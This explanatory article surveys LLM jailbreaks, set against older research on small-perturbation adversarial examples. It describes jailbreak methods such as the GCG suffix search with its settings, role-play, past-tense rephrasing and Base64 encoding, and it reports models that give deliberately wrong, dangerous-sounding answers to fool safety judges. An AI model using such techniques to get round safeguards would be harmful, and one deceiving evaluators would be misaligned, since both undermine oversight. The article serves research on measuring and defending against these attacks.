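# Hand-written semantic jailbreaks and small-perturbation research

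## Background: safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks became widely known soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when social media users began to share the role-plays and odd instructions that had got them past its refusals. Researchers had by then studied attacks on neural networks for about ten years, mostly in image recognition. Most of those attacks changed a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. Many jailbreaks, by contrast, are readable text, and some run to several pages.

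### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model is first trained to predict text. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable at each position in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. To answer a question, the finished model picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

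That sum does not distinguish a recipe for poison from a recipe for soup. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The Spokesman-Review, first published in The New York Times in 2026) reports that these systems, in their raw form, can explain how to buy illegal firearms online. Developers therefore train the model further, using techniques that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "post-training". Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse some requests. A refusal is a reply that declines the request, often with a sentence of explanation. Developers show the model thousands of requests that it should not answer. People, or another model, compare possible replies, and the training shifts the weights towards the replies they prefer. Developers want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims conflict when a request is harmful.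 *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) says that companies typically resolve the conflict by training the model to give up helpfulness.

Safety training makes models less likely to answer requests for disallowed content. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to such requests 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, a figure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) cite in *Jailbroken*, an early systematic study of jailbreaks. But safety training covers much less than the training before it. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which follows the earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues, a model acquires its general abilities from extensive data and its refusals from a relatively limited set.

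 A model may therefore be able to read a request in a form for which its safety training held no examples at all.

Developers also have to specify in words what the model should refuse, and an instruction such as "Do not help with harm" has no formal definition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with the older work on images, where an attack succeeded if it changed each pixel by no more than a stated amount and the classifier then gave the wrong label. A computer could check both conditions. Whether a paragraph of advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they already know, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, add that the answer varies with culture, upbringing and age.

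This vagueness is a problem for safety training, but it doesn't fully explain jailbreaks, because training can fail to enforce even a precise rule on unusual inputs. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) showed this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, using the rule that a model must never output the word "purple". They trained three small open models on questions that invite the word. On new questions of this kind, the best-trained version of each model avoided it every time. When asked what red and blue make, for example, one described a colour "intermediate between the two". The researchers then used automated search to find strings of text to add to the questions. With these strings added, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A filter that scans the output for "purple" does stop the attack, but only because the rule is exact,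 and nobody can write an equivalent filter for harm.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request P, which the model was trained to refuse, by submitting a modified request P′. They sorted the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which included answers that drifted to another subject.

In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models a secret key, a harmless stand-in for dangerous information, and told them not to repeat it to the user. Suppose a user asks for the key outright and the model declines. The user then requests the same information in a different form, by asking for a short scene in which a guard reads the key aloud to a colleague. If the model includes the key in the scene, it has disclosed what it had just withheld.

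The researchers tried to trick models in this way and sorted what worked into five strategies:

- asking for an apparently innocent task that leads to the forbidden output
- reinterpreting the rules in misleading legal language
- disguising the request
- announcing a new or updated rule
- asking the model to simulate or discuss a hypothetical situation.

From these they built 745 test cases across 14 scenarios, and a short program checked each answer against the rule, so there was no dispute about what counted as a violation. Most models of that period failed many of the cases, though GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. Protecting the secret key is only a stand-in for refusing harmful requests, because the model is given the rule as an instruction in the conversation, whereas it learns to refuse through training. The two abilities don't always improve together, since the safety-tuned chat versions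 of Llama 2 and Gemma followed the researchers' rules worse than the untuned versions did.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to a model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the replies, which is enough to try a role-play prompt. Wei and colleagues had this kind of access through a chat interface, without the weights or training data, and could not change the developer's standing instructions. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, and can calculate how a change in the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

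Developers also attack their own models, a practice usually called "red teaming". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the whole range of adversarial tests that probe a system for undesirable behaviour. Red teams traditionally looked for examples of failures that developers could then train against. Models can still be jailbroken after this training. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, the kind that had informed safety training, and their attacks succeeded on all of them.

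### How researchers measure success

Red teamers increasingly measure how often an attack works, as well as collecting examples. A researcher applies the attack to a set of test requests, and a judge decides which of the model's replies comply with the original request. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. The rate depends partly on the choice of test requests and judge, and both have caused problems.

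Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 requests generated by a language model, contains 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. Other sets contain questions that no one could answer, or that models answer without any attack. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests in six categories, all with answers that a person could check.

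Human judges are slow and expensive, so early studies used a list of refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. This overstates success badly. An earlier study had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for merely translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they found replies that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own judge is a language model with written scoring instructions:

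score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A polite, willing but useless reply scores close to zero. On 1,361 replies that people had also scored from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the attacks by 0.484 on average, while the new judge overrated them by 0.012.

Part of the gap arises because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on ordinary exam questions put to GPT-4o. The methods that most suppressed refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality in both tests.

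Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that two judges can report very different success rates. They translated 50 requests into less common languages and gave them to three small open models. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

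Studies disagree about how accurate the better judges are. Yujie Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common ones with human labels on two sets of replies, and the best agreed with people in 92.3% and 95.2% of cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance on average. Differences between the samples explain at least some of this gap. In the second study, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. This made the test harder, but it is still relevant because success rates are calculated from the replies that a judge marks as harmful. People can also disagree about what counts as success. The labellers in the second study were told to count an evident attempt to comply even if the content would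 not work, whereas Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether the answer was useful.

Some models make the judge's task harder still. *Strategic Dishonesty* describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong, such as a synthesis route for chemicals that do not exist. These answers fooled every judge the researchers tested that looked only at the output.

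A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p = 0.01 and the chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90. They also sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The stricter judge counted half of the requests as successes, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly.

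### Strings from a search, and text from a person

Some jailbreaks come from automated search. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and scores the string by how likely it makes the model to begin its reply by agreeing. It then swaps tokens, keeps changes that raise the score and repeats this for hundreds of steps. The resulting suffix is usually unreadable. In the secret-key study and its companion scenarios, Mu and colleagues found that adding such suffixes to direct requests cut the share of prohibitions that Vicuna 7B, a small model, respected from 69.6% to 17.0%. The search needs white-box access, but Schwinn and colleagues point to evidence that suffixes found on small open models also work on much larger closed ones.

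Other jailbreaks are readable text written by a person. The writer may invent a character, claim a professional reason or approach the subject over several messages. These attacks are called semantic jailbreaks because their effect depends on the meaning of the text. The writer needs no gradients or knowledge of the model's weights. Hand-written attacks have also performed well compared with automated ones, and Rando and colleagues argue that people still find worst-case inputs that optimization misses. However, some automated methods also produce readable requests, using a second language model to write and revise them.

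Optimized suffixes have an obvious ancestor in the small image changes that researchers had studied since 2014, but role-play jailbreaks do not. A role-play may replace the whole input, and it isn't designed to go unnoticed. Wei and colleagues point out that it is meant to draw out something the model can do, whereas the older attacks were meant to cause a mistake. Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) treats jailbreaks as part of the same adversarial problem that the field has studied for a decade, and argues that researchers now test defences less rigorously than they did then. Rando and colleagues think the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. It is unclear whether ten years of work on tiny input changes taught researchers anything about attacks that people write in plain language.

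## The small-perturbation model and its assumptions

Image classifiers began to match people on several standard tests in about 2013, as Goodfellow recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). In a paper presented in 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could make such a classifier mislabel it. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Over the following years, most research on adversarial examples dealt with one mathematical version of this problem.

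### The formal model

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A classifier f takes such a list, x, and returns a label. The attacker starts with a clean input x, which the classifier correctly labels y, and looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change as a single number, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed. Any δ within the budget is a norm-bounded perturbation, and the inputs the attacker can reach with these perturbations form a norm ball around x.

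There are several ways to measure size. The table compares two changes to a picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each and brightness values from 0 to 1. (ℓ0 is strictly a count, but researchers treat it as a norm.)

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel changed by 0.5 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels changed | 1 | 784 |
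| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.5 | 7.84 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The choice of norm determines which attacks a budget allows. Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST that were only 2.83 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to another 4 moved it by 4.8 but left it perfectly readable. An ℓ2 budget that allowed the noise would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9. The ℓ∞ norm ordered these changes more sensibly, with the noise at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76, and it became the usual choice for pictures. For text, the budget is a maximum number of changed characters or words.

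### A worked example

During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient of the loss shows which way to adjust each weight to make the output less wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same calculation in reverse. They kept the weights θ as they were and adjusted the pixels to make the output more wrong:

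δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises each pixel value by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε otherwise. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that a large network gave to a photograph.

CIFAR10 is a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values between 0 and 255. A common budget is ε = 8 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change each value by up to 8. If the red value of one pixel is 100, the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. FGSM sets it to 108 if the gradient for that value is positive and to 92 if it is negative, and treats the other 3,071 values the same way.

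A change of 8 is hard to see, but the effects add up across all 3,072 values. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the attack moves the total by 8 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 246. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple classifier to share its weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on that explanation when it found that networks were less linear in the direction of an FGSM attack than in random directions.

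FGSM takes one large step, although the gradient may change along the way. This may be why a larger budget helps it so little: *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of roughly 63–69% on a large photograph collection for budgets from 2 to 32. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

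xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR10, from a random starting point within the budget. Suppose the red value starts at 103. Two upward steps take it to 105 and then 107. A third would take it to 109, so Π returns it to the upper limit of 108. If the gradient is then negative, the next step lowers the value to 106.

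The extra steps lower accuracy further. A network trained to resist attacks labelled 87.3% of clean CIFAR10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### Adversarial training and certificates

The special training, called adversarial training, aims to solve this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

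The inner part is the attack, a search for the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average (E) over all the pictures. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures, adjusts the weights to classify the altered versions correctly, and then attacks the adjusted network with the next batch.

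Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM, which cut one network's error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise barely helped. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained against FGSM had no resistance to PGD. They trained against PGD instead. Even after 100,000 random restarts on each of several pictures, PGD kept reaching similar losses, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their MNIST network kept at least 89.3% accuracy against every attack they tried at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR10, the same type of network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean pictures with ordinary training, and training against PGD lowered this by about eight percentage points.

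These figures show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that all attacks within the budget will fail. For a picture x with label y, it establishes that f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A developer can report the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeds. The proof covers only the stated norm and budget. Researchers have since adapted certificates to language models, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines some of the results.

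### Five assumptions

The model rests on five assumptions, each of which made research easier.

1. There is a clean input. The attacker starts with a normal picture whose correct label someone has already recorded. Standard test sets contain thousands of these, so researchers could compare a classifier's accuracy on the same pictures before and after an attack.
2. A small distance guarantees that the correct answer has not changed. Nobody has labelled the altered picture, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. Researchers reuse the old label instead. Some limit is necessary because, as Rando and colleagues point out, replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack. "Dog" would then be the right answer.
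3. The change must go unnoticed. This is the imperceptibility assumption. It made the failures striking, since people saw the same picture twice and the classifier gave two answers. It also suggested a security threat, in which an attacker gets an altered picture past a human observer.
4. The budget is fixed. Attackers and defenders agree on a norm and a value of ε beforehand, which makes results from different papers comparable and gives a certificate a definite set of inputs to cover.
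5. Success is a formal loss that an algorithm can optimize. A wrong label is easy to check, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel. Rando and colleagues say that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases.

Assumptions 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A thick line across a handwritten 7 is obvious to anyone, but the digit is still a 7. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, describes a trade-off in choosing ε, where a larger value fools the classifier more often but makes the change easier for a person to detect. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that ε is kept small to hide the change. He thinks researchers should make ε as large as they can without altering the correct answer, because this lets them test the classifier on more inputs.

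### Do real attackers need to hide?

Many papers on defences presented small perturbations as a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed this work and inferred the same basic rules from well over fifty papers. In nearly all of them, the attacker received a randomly chosen test input and could alter it only within a norm limit. The researchers then looked for real attackers who faced such limits. They grouped attackers by what they are free to submit:

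| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No compelling example |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and human guards |
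| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

They also distinguished attackers by whether they need a specific error or any error, how much they know about the system, and whether they move before or after the defender.

The boxing stream shows why imperceptibility often doesn't matter. The pirate wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, and viewers will put up with odd cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers don't need to start from a clean input, because they can compose a whole message or image from scratch, as the writer of a jailbreak can. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer, but an attacker who can't make the change invisible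 can still use a visible one.

Papers on defences often mentioned a stop sign with tiny alterations that would make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, they argue that instead of altering a number plate, a driver could spray it with a coating that overexposes photographs.

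More simply still, an attacker can change nothing. If a classifier mislabels 5% of normal pictures, an attacker can submit normal pictures until one is mislabelled. Several defences against small perturbations increased the error rate on clean inputs, which made this "test set attack" easier. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate passage. He thought the total number of possible errors usually mattered less for security than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

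Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most pictures it is a large change in every norm. The researchers tested how well a norm-based defence protects against visible changes, using the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained. When they altered only the background around each digit, without trying to hide it, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew lines across digits at random angles, which required no knowledge of the network. Half of these attacks succeeded within six attempts.

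Companies were not very interested in the small-perturbation threat either. *Ares* (2022), which proposes a more realistic simulation of attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to deal with them. One comment was that the subject "looks futuristic".

### Removing the budget

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", no longer thought that it should imply a small change. He preferred to define it as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. His example was a photograph he had taken to confuse a classifier. It showed an apple in a mesh bag, which the classifier described only as "material".

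A definition this broad needs another way to establish the correct answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which human judges would decide. Defenders would submit classifiers that label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers would have white-box access and could submit any picture. An attack would succeed if every judge agreed that the picture clearly showed, say, a bird, and the classifier confidently called it a bicycle. One such mistake would defeat a defence. To stop classifiers from always abstaining, the rules required them to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

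These rules remove the clean input, the distance limit and the need for stealth (assumptions 1 to 4), although attackers could still use gradients to search for mistakes. But the organizers had to pay people to check the attacks, and they planned to limit teams to ten submissions a day. They also had to choose a task on which people almost never disagree. Telling birds from bicycles is such a task, but many judgments about language are not.

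### Text attacks before 2022

Researchers working on text had already had problems with assumption 2. An attacker can't add 0.007 to a word, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A paraphrase is the nearest equivalent of an invisible change to a picture. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes early attempts at this, including rewriting rules that keep the meaning and networks that generate paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure. Spammers used the cruder method of misspelling the words that filters searched for.

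Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that read a paragraph from Wikipedia and answer a question about it. They added a whole sentence to the end of the paragraph instead of disguising a change. One question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the correct answer was Prague. To distract the system, one might add that someone else moved to Chicago in 1881. This sentence is easy to see and shares many words with the question, but it has no bearing on the answer.

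To produce these sentences, their program changed key words in the question to opposites or related terms, chose a false answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between a system's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In another version, an automated search added ten words with no regard for grammar, and the average for four systems fell to about 7%. The resulting gibberish resembled the optimized suffixes that researchers later used against chatbots.

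People coped much better than the systems, with scores falling only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the researchers added one randomly chosen distracting sentence to each paragraph. Jia and Liang concluded that the reading systems had the opposite weakness to image classifiers, which are too sensitive to changes that don't matter. The reading systems were too stable, failing to react when a few different words changed a sentence's meaning.

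This suggests that training against small perturbations might not help, and *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) supports that view. The researchers trained reading systems on small perturbations calculated from gradients. The best system also scored highest on Jia and Liang's altered paragraphs, but mostly because it was better at the ordinary test. It gained little resistance to the distracting sentences. This is early evidence that robustness to small numerical changes doesn't carry over to attacks that people help write, though it comes from one task and systems much weaker than current chatbots.

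### Small changes that alter the correct answer

Assumption 2 can fail for pictures too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the correct answer but not the classifier's answer, which they call "invariance-based" adversarial examples. In one, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and classifiers trained for robustness still labelled it a 3.

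The researchers used a program to generate 100 altered MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, and one researcher edited another 50 by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and normal digits. The program's edits changed the digit that people saw in 37% of cases, and the hand edits did so in 88%.

They gave the same pictures to a certified classifier, whose developers had proved that it labeled 87% of test digits correctly and that no change within this budget could alter those labels. On the program's pictures, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the classifier's answer would stay the same, and for many of these pictures the answer should have changed. An undefended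 network did better on the successful attacks than any of the robust networks in the main comparison.

A different value of ε would not solve the problem. For each picture, there is a smallest change that alters the correct label. If ε is smaller than that change, the classifier may still fail on larger changes that are harmless, such as a slight shift of the whole picture, and if ε is larger, training teaches the classifier to ignore a change that matters. A better distance measure would have to place every picture closer to all the pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one. But anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as the original classification task.

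MNIST budgets are unusually large, so the effect is easier to produce there than on photographs, but it occurs on photographs too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR10 pictures that a leading robust network had misclassified. Using labels from people and from GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of them invalid, so more than a quarter of the network's apparent errors were not clear errors. In some of the invalid pictures, the original object was no longer recognisable, and in others the attack had added something that looked like an object from another class.

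### The case for the small budget

The small-perturbation model can still be useful despite these limitations, because not all of its supporters claimed that it described real attackers. Goodfellow calls it a "toy game" and compares it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient. The rules are clear, but the problem is still very difficult. Mądry and colleagues saw robustness against a precisely defined set of attacks as a step towards fully resistant models.

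*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists scientific reasons to study small changes as well as protection against attackers. It notes that tiny changes can reduce a classifier from better than human accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from a person. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Rando and colleagues describe resistance within a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier that fails on imperceptible changes will also fail against an attacker who can make larger ones.

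*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, offers a less flattering explanation. It suggests that the problem may have attracted so much work because researchers could state it in one short equation and didn't need to know about any particular application.

Defences were hard to evaluate even in this simple game. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually report how a defence performs against the attacks they have tried. Later studies had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their developers claimed.

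Goodfellow had hoped that a simple solution to the toy game would also work on inputs that are harder to test, but by 2018 he called the outcome disappointing. The best defences came from training directly on the quantity the test measured, and they did not hold outside the norm ball. Researchers had broken Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the most robust of its time in the ℓ∞ norm, with attacks that used the ℓ1 norm instead. In 2025, Rando and colleagues still described robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as largely unsolved.

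## What makes a jailbreak semantic

An unreadable string and a short story can both get a model to answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Aaditya Pratap, Harsh Kasyap and Somanath Tripathy needed to tell these attacks apart in *Breaking the Assumptions*, where they tested six defences. They call a jailbreak semantic if it meets two conditions:

1. The text is fluent, and its perplexity is in the range of ordinary writing.
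2. No compact string in it would disarm the attack if someone deleted it, because the attack lies in what the text says.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A string has a perplexity of 1,000 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/1,000. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of the strings from GCG searches had a perplexity above 1,000.

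The second condition is easiest to see when a model must keep a key secret. Suppose one attacker asks for the key and adds twenty strange tokens. Deleting the tokens leaves a plain question, which the model declines. Another attacker asks for a scene in which a guard reads the key aloud. This prompt has no comparable part to delete, because the scene is what the attacker is requesting.

### The optimized suffix

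The twenty odd tokens come from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, who introduced GCG. They left the harmful request r unchanged and searched for a suffix s that minimizes this loss:

L(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

The target t is an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The restatement matters because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

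The suffix had 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps. At each step, the program used gradients to pick 256 promising replacements for each token. It then tried 512 of these 5,120 swaps and kept the best.

A single suffix that the researchers optimized on 25 requests to a small Llama 2 model also worked on 84% of 100 new requests. They then tested suffixes from small open models on closed models, using 388 requests. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests when nothing was added. At least one suffix worked for 46.9% of the requests on GPT-4, but for only 2.1% on Claude 2.

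This method keeps much of the small-perturbation model, including a fixed starting text, a set number of tokens, a formal loss and a search that uses gradients, but it drops the requirement that changes be imperceptible. Zou and colleagues note that people can nearly always see a changed token, so earlier attacks on text classifiers often allowed only synonyms, to keep the correct label the same. They considered chatbots a simpler case because no change to a prompt should make a model produce harmful content, so any change that does counts as an attack.

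The number of tokens in a suffix was a setting for the search and did not limit what an attacker could submit. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%. On GPT-4 it lowered the rate from 29.1% to 24.2%, because the longer string more often made the request unclear to the model.

### Hard cases

Encoded text meets only one of the two conditions. In Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". A model that has learned the encoding can read a whole request in this form. The request keeps its meaning and has no short string to delete, but the text isn't fluent.

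An attack can also be unnoticeable without being semantic. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, using characters that do not appear on screen.

A computer can write a semantic jailbreak. In a method called PAIR, one language model argues with another until the second complies. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with GCG as a "token-level" attack, which they define as one that produces statistically unusual strings, often with a compact suffix. PAIR fits this definition poorly, because an argument in plain sentences is fluent and doesn't depend on a suffix.

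Semantic jailbreaks can also be very small. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) describes models that refuse a request in the present tense but answer when it is rephrased as a question about the past. A harmless equivalent changes two words, turning "How do I bake bread?" into "How did people bake bread?" Both versions are fluent, and the first can't be recovered from the second just by deleting words.

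Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5. One of the researchers then reworded the readable part of each prompt, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. Often, asking for a tutorial instead of instructions was enough.

| Attack | Semantic? | Who or what writes it | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long role-play | Yes | Usually a person | Up to several pages |
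| Past-tense question | Yes | A person or a program | A few words |
| Argument from an attacking model | Yes | A language model | Often the whole prompt |
| Request in Base64 | Partly, since it has meaning but isn't fluent | A person with a converter | Every character |
| Optimized suffix | No | A search program | 20 tokens in the original study |

"Semantic", "hand-written" and "large" are therefore three separate properties. They are easy to confuse because a typical role-play jailbreak has all three. A defence that stops long prompts may not stop a two-word change, and evidence about what people write may not apply to fluent machine-written attacks.

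### The "no counterpart" argument

There is a short argument that the older research has no counterpart for semantic jailbreaks:

1. Results about norm-bounded perturbations cover only inputs within a fixed distance of a clean input whose correct answer is known.
2. Semantic jailbreaks are not such inputs.
3. The results therefore tell us nothing about whether a semantic jailbreak will succeed.

The first premise is true of certificates by definition, and it is also true of measured accuracy. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained stayed largely accurate under perturbations within its budget, but not under changes measured in a different norm.

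Rando and colleagues defend something close to the second premise. They say researchers put a norm ball around each picture because the correct answer depended on the picture. A chatbot should never produce harmful text, whatever the input, so the ball has no obvious centre.

The five assumptions of the small-perturbation model show in more detail where the two problems differ:

1. **There is a clean input.** An attacker who writes a role-play starts with a blank page. Wei and colleagues note that people can build jailbreaks without reference to any particular input, as templates that take one request after another.
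2. **A small distance guarantees the same correct answer.** Changing "How do I open my safe?" to "How do I open my neighbour's safe?" adds one word and may change the right answer. A long story around the second question may leave the right answer as it was.
3. **The change must go unnoticed.** The attacker is usually the user, who has nobody to deceive about what the prompt looks like.
4. **The budget is fixed.** Rando and colleagues say that researchers almost always let attackers submit any text. Some also let them retrain the model or remove parts of it.
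5. **Success is a formal loss that an algorithm can optimize.** No formula defines harm. The loss that Zou and colleagues used rewards an agreeable opening, which is only a substitute for a harmful answer.

The third and clearest difference is that a malicious user has no need for a "stealthy" attack, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Pirates who stream a boxing match must keep the picture watchable for their audience, but the writer of a jailbreak is also the person who wants the answer, and so has no other audience to satisfy. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, a role-play belongs with spam, because the attacker can write anything that carries the required content.

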